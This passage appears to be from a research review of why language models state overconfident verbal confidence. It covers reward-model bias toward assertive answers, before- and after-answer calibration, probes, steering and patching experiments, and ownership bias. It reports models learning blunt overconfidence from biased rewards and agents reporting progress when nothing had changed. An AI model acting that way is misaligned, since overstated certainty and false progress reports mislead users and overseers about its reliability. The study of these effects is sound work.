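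The same bias might also produce answer-independence. If a higher score earns more reward whether the answer is right or wrong, the best policy is to state the top score every time, which is both overconfident and independent of the answer. Llama's results fit this. After training with the original reward model, its AUROC on SciQ was 0.65 when the training included no requests for confidence and 0.50 when it did. With those requests, its AUROC on the other five sets was between 0.50 and 0.52. In that case, the bias would cause both overconfidence and answer-independence, and neither would explain the other.

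Newer reward models have the bias too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and compared the rewards. All five reward models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than the reverse, whereas a sensible reward model would favour the hedged ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they preferred it to a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. Still, the level of confidence that a reward model favours can be partly related to correctness. When Fein and colleagues instead appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, the favoured level had a correlation of up to 0.35 with whether the reward model had identified the right answer, although the correlation was practically zero for the weakest model. They did not test whether language models trained with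 these reward models acquire the same biases.

The bias probably starts with people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in the human preference data used for RLHF. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews later work, human raters are also less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text.

Models may also pick up confident phrasing from text, without being rewarded for it. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training examples that most influenced a stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply to it. They estimated each example's influence by comparing how training on it and training on the model's output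 would change the network. For OLMo2-13B, an open model with public training data, the question-and-answer examples had more influence than the confidence examples in only about 44% of the comparisons. For the smaller OLMo2-7B it was about 59%, so the confidence examples don't have more influence in every model. The method also doesn't show whether the influential examples push confidence up or down.

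### If nothing corrects the default

Seo and colleagues could accept all of this and still defend their claim. They could reply that the high default, wherever it comes from, does harm because the answer never corrects it. In the example with 100 answers, going from "always 95%" to "95% if right, 40% if wrong" lowers confidence in the 40 wrong answers by 55 points. Overconfidence falls from 35 points to 13, even though confidence in the right answers stays the same. The reply is especially strong for models already near the top of the scale, because what they learn from the answer can lower their confidence a lot but can hardly raise it. It would also explain why confidence stayed high when Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding, since only the default remained.

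This seems right but incomplete, because the correction requires confidence that is sensitive to whether the answer is correct, and answer-dependence alone doesn't guarantee that. The models that Kim and Kang tested responded to the answer but still gave plausible wrong answers high confidence. If Wang and Stengel-Eskin are right about suggestibility, reading an answer can even raise a model's confidence in it, so a model could become more overconfident by paying more attention to what it wrote. A model that cannot tell whether Nevada or California is right cannot correct much by considering its answer, although it could still state lower confidence.

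Lowering the default also removes overconfidence, without any new information about the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into a corrected figure. They fitted the curve on half of the answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave to PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on the other half. ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008. As long as the curve slopes upwards, it keeps the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that writes the confidence may impose a high default, and they leave open how much post-training contributes to that default.

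Whether answer-independence is the "primary" cause therefore depends partly on what one wants to fix. If average confidence should match accuracy, the default level is the more direct target, and a developer can correct it from outside the model. But a lower default does little to help a user decide whether to believe "California". For that, the model has to take the answer into account. The success of Seo and colleagues' training method cannot settle the matter, because the method both separates right answers from wrong ones and pushes their average confidence towards 50%.

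Their reply also assumes that producing an answer gives the model useful information for estimating its confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) hypothesizes the opposite, that doing the task interferes with estimating confidence and so causes overconfidence. As a remedy, it proposes asking the model how many of a set of questions it can answer correctly, in a separate request that does not ask for the answers.

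## Is confidence better when it is asked for before the answer, after it, or without it?

A model's stated confidence should be better after answering than before if the model takes its answer into account, unless answering itself inflates its confidence. If it ignores the answer, it has only the question to go by both times, so its confidence should be no better afterwards. Researchers have compared confidence stated before and after answering in several settings, and the results differ between models and tasks.

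### P(IK) and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the contrast with two probabilities. P(True), which Xia and colleagues also used, is the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether a specific answer is true, so it estimates P(correct | question, answer). P(IK), short for "I know", estimates P(correct | question), the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

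Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained the model to predict its own success through it, so the model did not state P(IK) in words. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the target was the model's success rate on that question. A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

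Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model separated new trivia questions that it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86, but it reached only 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the task is to complete a passage. The researchers also prompted models for P(True), the probability that an answer they had already given was correct. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples, and the researchers noted that models tend to find their own answers plausible. Because they trained the model for the first estimate and only prompted it for the second, their results don't show whether it is better to ask before or after.

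### What the answer should change

If a model used its information perfectly, its confidence before answering would have the same average as its confidence after answering. In the invented example about Mike Tyson's boxing license, the model should state 70% beforehand, which is the average of its 90% for "Nevada" and 10% for "California", weighted by how often it gives each answer.

Seeing the answer should therefore spread confidence out, which raises AUROC, but it gives no reason for average confidence to fall. If the average changes, at least one of the two estimates was biased. AUROC is a better test than ECE of whether a model's confidence uses information from its answer, because ECE can also change when confidence shifts up or down overall.

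### The same questions, before and after

Kale compared confidence stated before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, without trying to solve it. It then answered the problem and, in a separate request, estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The problems came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall (such as TriviaQA), logic (such as RiddleBench) and mathematics (such as GSM8K).

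| Domain | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Factual recall | Open models (average) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logic | GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
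| Logic | Open models (average) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | Open models (average) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Averaged over the two closed models, ECE in mathematics fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Nearly all of the rise in AUROC came from Claude, whose estimates before answering were no better than chance. Elsewhere the gains were mostly modest, and Claude's AUROC on logic fell.

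The open models improved more consistently. All five had a higher AUROC after answering in all three domains, by 0.02 to 0.08. Any one of these gains could be noise, since the results varied by about as much between repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all fifteen comparisons. A model whose confidence did not depend on its answer at all should not have improved. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that the answer has little effect on confidence, because the average AUROC after answering was still poor, at 0.59 to 0.66.

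The closed-model figures need some caution. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports the same comparison for the same two models, and 22 of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures match those in the table after rounding. But the two papers describe different prompts, and the later one used only one dataset per domain, so it is unclear which questions the figures belong to. The two figures that differ are both ECEs for logic, and one of them reverses a result. After answering, Claude's ECE on logic falls to 0.27 in the earlier paper but rises from 0.34 to 0.47 in the later one. Its Brier score in the later paper also gets worse, from 0.316 to 0.456, which makes the rise more believable than the fall. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can sometimes create false certainty.

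The later paper also includes 201 questions about local events, written by native speakers of Marathi, on which the models were likely to know little. Both models were better calibrated on these questions when they gave their confidence after answering. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.38 to 0.26 for Claude, whereas on TriviaQA it had hardly changed. Perhaps a model's confidence reflects how little it knows only after it has tried to answer. Kale also examined 200 wrong answers from the main experiment by hand and found that confidence generally fell after answering, but for answers with fabricated facts it still averaged 76%, down from 84%.

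These results don't isolate the effect of the answer itself, because the models also reasoned before they gave the second estimate. They could therefore check a worked solution rather than only a final number. This could explain why the largest gain was in mathematics, and it would fit Podolak and Verma's finding that a few hundred tokens of reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek's confidence. *Beyond Calibration* also capped replies at 450 tokens. If the cap cut off some mathematical solutions, the models could have recognized those as failures without judging any answer.

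The wording of the requests differed too. In the earlier paper, only the first request included an instruction to think about possible failure modes. If this made the models more cautious, it would have reduced their overconfidence before answering, and answering would have improved calibration by more than the table shows.

### More information than the models state

For the open models, Kale also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Before the answer, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of the stated confidence by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. After the answer, it was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. The probes also had a lower ECE, by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual questions and logic but by much less on mathematics.

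Even probes that read the network before it answered did slightly better than the confidence the models stated afterwards. The probes' average AUROC was 0.70 on factual questions, against 0.66 for stated confidence, and 0.63 against 0.59 on logic. In mathematics the two were almost equal. So a missing answer cannot be the only problem, because the models' stated confidence also left out much of the information available in the network from the question alone.

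The comparison favours the probes, which learned from about a thousand labelled examples of the same kind of question, while the models had no such training in stating confidence. Much of the improvement in ECE may come from learning how often the model is right. This matters less for AUROC, which ignores the overall level of confidence, though a probe can still learn which kinds of question in a dataset tend to be hard.

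Kale trained another predictor to imitate the after-answer probe using only the activations from before the answer. By the paper's measure, it recovered 66% of the gap in AUROC between the two probes on factual questions and 59% on logic, but only 32% in mathematics. So once the model has read a trivia question, its activations already contain much of the information that the answer would add, while in mathematics more of that information seems to come from working through the problem.

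### Asking without an answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports the main evidence on the other side. Its remedy for overconfidence, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), asks for confidence on ten questions at a time and asks for the answers separately. The paper tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate.

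Comparing AFCE with ordinary stated confidence would change two things at once, because ordinary confidence concerns a single question and comes with an answer. The paper's "quiz" condition makes a fairer control. There the model answers the same ten questions first and then estimates how many it got right. Average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points, was:

| Model | One question, with answer | Ten questions, after answering | Ten questions, without answering |
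|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results because its own column of averages swaps most of the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The paper's headline claim that AFCE cut GPT-4o's average error by 58.4% therefore gives Claude's figure. GPT-4o's error fell by 43%, and about half of that reduction came from grouping the questions rather than from not answering them first. For Llama and Claude, most or all of the improvement came from not answering first.

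The benefit was largest on hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 48.5 points with ordinary stated confidence, 30.6 in the quiz condition and 16.1 with AFCE. On easy questions, AFCE often made calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, and its ECE rose from 1.4 points with ordinary confidence to 17.1 with AFCE. With accuracy that high, most of this error must be underconfidence. AFCE seems to lower confidence in general, which helps where confidence was too high.

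Open-ended questions gave a similar result. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 36% right in both the quiz and AFCE conditions, but its average confidence was 78% in the quiz condition and 25% with AFCE. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for AFCE, which cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap was 11 points with AFCE, still far smaller than the 42 points in the quiz condition. However, the questions were in groups of ten, so there were only ten estimates to average.

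AFCE also doesn't help with deciding which answer in a group to believe, because if a model estimates that it will get seven out of ten right, every answer has the same 70% confidence. The paper shows that asking for confidence without an answer can improve calibration, but it reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show that the model's confidence is any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

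All three models date from the first half of 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the ten-question test on newer ones. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *LLM Microscope*, but they asked one question at a time, and their six models are also old, and smaller. They asked each model to score from 0 to 100 either how confident it was about answering a question, without answering it, or how certain it was about an answer it had just given.

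On TriviaQA, three of the six models did better with their answer and three did better without it. Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.78 with its answer and 0.59 without it, while Gemma 2 9B had 0.59 with its answer and 0.74 without it. On MMLU, five of the six did better with the answer, but none had an AUROC above 0.63.

Gemma 2 9B is one of the models in which Seo and colleagues found answer-independence. Before it answered, its confidence evidently tracked fairly well which trivia questions it could answer, but it did so much less well when the model rated its own answer. If the model had only failed to use its answer, its confidence would have been about as good as before. Something about answering, or about the way Liu and colleagues asked for the score afterwards, seems to have made it worse.

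### Information and a push upward

Both sets of results make sense if answering gives the model information about whether it is right but also makes success look more likely in general. Suppose a model gets half its questions right and states 60% confidence for all of them beforehand. After answering, it uses the new information to add 15 points when it is right and subtract 15 when it is wrong, but seeing any finished answer adds another 20. It now states 95% for right answers and 65% for wrong ones. AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 1, and overconfidence from 10 points to 30.

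Which effect is stronger would then depend on the task. A worked mathematical solution contains a lot to check, so that information may outweigh the rise in confidence that comes from having given an answer. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which adds little information, but the model may still become more confident because it chose that letter. Part of this rise may be the model's preference for its own answers, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues investigated separately.

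Programming offers a harder test, because a finished piece of code can look convincing and still fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 software tasks. Other copies of each model estimated the chance of success, either after reading the existing code or after also seeing the proposed change. The estimates made beforehand had the higher AUROC for all three models:

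- GPT-5.2-Codex: 0.62 before and 0.58 after
- Gemini 3 Pro: 0.53 and 0.51
- Claude Opus 4.5: 0.64 and 0.55

None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither the estimates made before seeing the work nor those made after were clearly better calibrated. After seeing the work, GPT was slightly more overconfident, Claude slightly less, and Gemini, whose average estimate beforehand was 99%, much less. At most, the results show that seeing the work did not reliably help. One case shows how it could mislead an assessor, which put the chance of success at 45% before seeing any solution because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting, but gave 82% after seeing a plausible solution that failed.

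Claude's estimates during the work also suggest that having a finished solution itself raises confidence. The estimates averaged 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at the three-quarter point, with a larger drop on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). For completed solutions, the average was 61%. The assessors saw different material and instructions at each stage, so completion may not account for the whole rise from 17% to 61%.

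Evidence from other long tasks is also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated homes and found that their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task went on. But the models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and these mistakes raised their confidence.

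If such a push exists, a different request might counteract it. Kaddour and colleagues told some assessors to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating its chance of success. ECE fell for all three models, including from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence dropped by about the same amount for working and failing code, so the instruction lowered its estimates without making them more informative. For Gemini and Claude, confidence dropped more for failing code than for working code (16 points compared with 8 for Claude), and AUROC rose. With only 100 tasks, the difference between the drops for failing and working code could be due to chance.

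Another option is to keep both estimates, as Finlay and colleagues do, because a model can be good at judging which questions it can handle but poor at judging its own answers.

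## Does the network use the answer when it computes confidence?

Comparing confidence before and after an answer examines only a model's outputs. Researchers can also change the model's computation partway through and see whether its stated confidence changes. Two 2026 studies did this. In one, a model's confidence depended heavily on its answer. In the other, confidence depended on the answer but hardly on whether that answer was correct.

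### A rating stored just after the answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. Every layer updates these numbers, partly with information that attention brings in from earlier tokens, but never with information from later ones. So if the activations at the token right after an answer already contain a confidence rating, and the request for confidence comes later in the text, the network must have computed that rating before the request appeared.

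*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests whether a model uses its answer when it computes confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave the model a TriviaQA question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" without any reasoning. Gemma's confidence was fairly informative under this prompt, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

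The paper compared two explanations of how the network computes its confidence. The network might compute it only at the colon just before the confidence phrase, by going back to the question and answer. Or it might rate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the rating at the line break and retrieve it later. The paper calls this second explanation cached retrieval.

They first used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations at a chosen token. To find the pattern, they averaged the activations over 25 answers with very high confidence and subtracted the average over 25 answers with very low confidence. Adding the pattern at the line break markedly raised the stated confidence on new questions, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, which is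 consistent with a rating that forms at the line break and later moves to the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon just before the answer. All 50 answers used to find the pattern were correct, so it reflects the difference between high and low confidence, not between right and wrong answers.

Steering can push a network into states it would not normally reach. Activation patching avoids some of this problem by copying activations from one run into another. In one experiment, researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with low confidence into the run for a question with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed it much less, so the effect came from the rating and not just from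 inserting content from another question. On MMLU, where nearly all of Gemma's ratings were high, the swaps worked mainly to raise confidence.

Attention blocking shows which route the information takes by setting the attention between two chosen tokens to zero, so nothing passes directly from one to the other. The researchers used a shorter prompt for this test, asking for a digit from 0 to 9, because the full instructions contain more than a hundred tokens that could carry the information by other routes.

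| Token that loses access | What it can no longer draw on | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon | Token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon | Line break | about 21% |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% |

Blocking the line break's access to the answer mattered most in layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon's access to the line break mattered most in layers 30 to 36. The information therefore seems to move from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

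These effects are modest, since about four ratings in five stayed the same. With the full prompt, the researchers cut off the answer more thoroughly. When no later token could draw on it, 70% of the ratings changed, and when only the line break could, 40% still changed. So a good part of the information passes through the line break, but much of it also reaches the rating in other ways. The blocking tests count against a computation at the final colon. They don't rule out confidence computed on request, although the researchers say they do, because the network could still evaluate the answer while processing the instructions, after the request has appeared.

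The 70% figure matters more for answer-independence than the exact route does. If Gemma's confidence hardly depended on its answer, cutting off access to that answer should have changed few ratings.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, erasing the information at the line break had no effect on confidence, probably because the reasoning before the answer contained the same information.

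### What the stored rating contains

The researchers tested whether the stored rating reflects only how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. Six summaries of the token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The 38% figure is probably too low. In another of the paper's analyses, which tuned the regression differently, activations at the line break after the answer explained about 75% of the variance, while those at the colon just before the answer explained about 20%. The colon comes after the whole question, so if stated confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, most of the information should already have been available there, but most of it appeared only once the answer was in the text.

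The paper concludes that stated confidence reflects a rich evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Some of what the network stores about its errors may also be missing from its stated confidence. In a follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models to check their answers and then correct them. Line-break activations helped predict which errors a model would detect, even after controlling for its stated confidence. They also predicted which errors it could correct, while nothing in the model's outputs did.

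### Components that push confidence up

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that make confidence too high. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered a factual question and then, in a second step, rated their answer from 0 to 99. To measure a model's leaning towards high scores before it wrote one, they compared logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible next token:

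S = (average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) − (average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30)

For numbers that take more than one token, only the first token counts. If S falls by 8, high scores become roughly 3,000 times less likely relative to low ones. Changes in S correlated with changes in the stated score, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

Next, they took questions the model had answered wrongly and ran each one twice, once with the wrong answer in the text and once with the correct answer. They kept the questions where the correct answer lowered S sharply. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two runs.

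The method is related to Integrated Gradients, which Seo and colleagues had used with an empty input as the baseline. Here the baseline was the same prompt with a different answer, so the method could not attribute the confidence to formatting or instructions.

A small part of the network accounted for most of the difference. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of it, and without them S fell by 75% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and eight of Qwen's top ten were the same on all three question sets.

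Zhao and colleagues then steered these components. From their activations they subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the run with the model's wrong answer and the run with the correct one. They tested this on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly:

| Model and questions | ECE before | Lowest ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
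| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |

The results look somewhat better than they should, because the paper chose the steering strength that worked best on the same questions it used for evaluation. Much of the gain also seems to come from lowering confidence on all questions. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the Brier score got worse even though calibration improved, the confidence probably became less informative about which answers are right. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this directly.

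Of the ten components that raised Qwen's confidence most, only about three were also among the top ten for retrieving its answers. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the network's confidence is high by default.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* offers more direct evidence that a model, Qwen3-4B, expresses certainty by default. The model read short logic stories and had to say, for instance, whether a pencil "is" or "might be" in a box. The researchers identified features, recurring patterns of activity that they could strengthen or suppress. Suppressing the top 20 features for uncertainty cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. When they suppressed the top 20 features for certainty instead, the model still sounded certain every time it should.

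Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident replies in words, but only one of 241 overconfident scores on a scale from 1 to 5. On the questions with overconfident scores, the model already gave the top score an average probability of 95%. But the request for a score didn't include an answer to the story's question, so this experiment supports the idea that the model gives high scores by default but doesn't test whether the network uses the answer.

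### Replacing the answer with something else

If the components found by Zhao and colleagues responded to the truth of an answer, only some replacements should lower confidence. They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. One question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model gave as "architect". The table shows what they put in its place, and the average change in S over all the selected questions for each kind of replacement:

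| Replacement for "architect" | Kind of replacement | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| politician | Correct answer | −8.50 |
| political leader | Correct answer in other words | −8.24 |
| priest | Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| board game | Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

Substituting the correct answer lowered the confidence signal about as much as substituting "board game" did. At least on these questions, confidence depended strongly on which answer was in the text but had little to do with whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. They describe this as consistent with the answer-independence that Seo and colleagues reported, but the control shows the opposite on these questions. If confidence did not depend on the answer, none of the replacements should have changed S.

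How Zhao and colleagues selected the questions limits this conclusion. They chose questions where the model rated its own wrong answer highly and the correct answer much lower, so the correct answer was bound to score badly. The other replacements were also likely to score badly, because the original answer's score was unusually high. The selection left out questions where the correct answer raised the signal. When Zhao and colleagues analysed those separately, none of the top ten components were in the first top ten.

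On questions not selected this way, Kim and Kang found that the correct answer received slightly more confidence (5.6 points) than a plausible wrong one. So the near-equal falls describe a certain kind of confident error and are not representative of stated confidence in general.

Zhao and colleagues' selection of questions may also explain how both sets of measurements can be right. Seo and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence for most pairs of answers, and large differences for a minority. Zhao and colleagues studied only the questions where the replacement changed a lot, so they may have been looking at the same minority, though in other models.

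### Padding and corrupted answers

The most direct conflict is over what happens when the answer is hidden from the model. The DeepMind researchers took 200 questions on which Gemma had given one of the top three confidence ratings. They replaced each answer token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token at the input) with an average over 100 other questions. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class, "No chance".

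They then restored the original activations at the line break, one layer at a time, while leaving the answer corrupted. Restoring layer 25 had the largest effect, recovering 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, a rating that had fallen from 95% to 5% would recover to about 27%. Restoring the activations at the next token recovered none of the lost confidence.

Seo and colleagues found the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which stayed highly confident with padding in place of the answer. The two tests differ in several ways:

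| | Padding test | Corruption test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Questions | TriviaQA (Llama), LogiQA (Mistral) | TriviaQA, only those with high confidence |
| Request for confidence | Before the answer, as part of the same task | After the answer, in a separate prompt |
| Replacement | Meaningless padding tokens | Average of many embeddings |
| Confidence afterwards | Mostly high | Lowest class |

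Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about as large as the models in the padding test, and restoring the line break again brought back some confidence. Corrupting the answer must therefore have lowered the model's confidence first. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected, even a model with 3 billion parameters became much less confident when its answer changed.

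The kind of replacement probably matters more. Padding gives a model nothing to evaluate, but an average of many embeddings matches no real word, and the network may treat it as a nonsense answer, for which "No chance" would be a sensible rating. The paper checks that its interventions keep the activations within their normal range at the line break and the token after it, but not at the corrupted answer. Kim and Kang's models reacted similarly to answers that belonged to an unrelated question.

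If so, the two results are compatible, because a model with a high default confidence may lower it only when the answer is plainly absurd. Neither test would then show whether the model can distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one, such as Nevada from California.

The prompts could also account for some of the difference. Gemma was given a finished answer and a separate request to judge how likely it was to be correct. The models in Seo and colleagues' study wrote an answer and then a score in a fixed format, and their AUROC was close to chance even with the answer still in place. The prompt can have a very large effect. Qwen 2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA with the DeepMind prompt, but 0.50 in *Not One Belief*, which asked for a number alongside the answer. There the model was *under*confident, stating 28% on average when 59% of its answers were right.

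Even if the network reads its confidence from the line break, as cached retrieval proposes, Seo and colleagues' attention analysis would not have missed the link to the answer by leaving that token out. They counted everything up to the token before "Confidence:" as part of the answer, including the line break. Averaging over this whole span could at most have diluted a strong contribution from that one token. A stored rating also can't explain the padding result, because the padded text contained no real answer to rate.

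The type of replacement and the prompt together seem the most likely explanation. A good test would apply both replacements to one model with one prompt, which neither paper did.

### Better signals inside the network

Kale's probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a similar gap and proposes a reason for it. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model answered, to predict the share of answers that were correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

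A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about how likely it is to be right, but that the model doesn't use this information when it states a number.

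The right angle between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Probes that point in unrelated directions can also give similar readings if the activations they measure tend to vary together.

The steering experiment is more convincing. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The network therefore held information that could have made its stated confidence much better calibrated, although reading it out required a trained probe and averaging 50 statements of confidence per question.

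In these experiments, though, the models rated their chance of solving a problem but didn't answer it. The probe and the steered confidence both estimate the question-level success rate, which would be the same whether the model answered Nevada or California. The results show that models leave information about the question out of their stated confidence, but they can't show whether models also leave out information about the answer.

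Miao and Ungar also argue that reasoning interferes with confidence, but they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine similarity between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and then a solution, the similarity was as low as −0.63. The reasoning itself could not have caused this change, though the demand to do both tasks may have.

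*Not One Belief* compares signals for answers that a model has already given, which is closer to the question of answer-independence. It measured how well four signals separated right from wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B on 195 TriviaQA questions. It then had a simulated user dispute each answer and suggest a plausible wrong one, and measured the signals again for the model's second answer:

| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the user disagrees |
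|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Average token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe of the answer's activations | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

For the first answer, all three internal signals did far better than the stated number. The size of such a gap depends on the method. When Kim and Kang kept the answers and stated confidence fixed but varied how they measured each score, the comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities changed. But the gap in *Not One Belief* is large, and Kale, as well as Xia and colleagues in their earlier comparison of P(True) with stated confidence, found a gap in the same direction.

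After the user disagreed, the probe lost most of its advantage. In a related test, the user only asked the model to answer again. For answers that were wrong both times, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct still rose by 0.32 on average. *Not One Belief* suggests that in this model the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, but it did not hold in four other models.

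A probe that separates right from wrong answers to a single question may therefore measure something that usually goes along with being right, such as how firmly the model is committed to its answer. Of the four signals, only P(True) did well both before and after the user disagreed.

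## Is a model surer of an answer because it is its own?

If a probe inside the network can track how firmly a model is committed to its answer, stated confidence may track this too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that models are overconfident partly because they are rating their own answers, an effect they call "ownership bias". On this account, stated confidence does depend on the answer, but more on who produced it than on whether it is correct.

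### The same answer in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text. A fixed set of formatting marks, called a chat template, shows which parts come from the user and which from the assistant (the model itself). Researchers can therefore write an answer into either turn.

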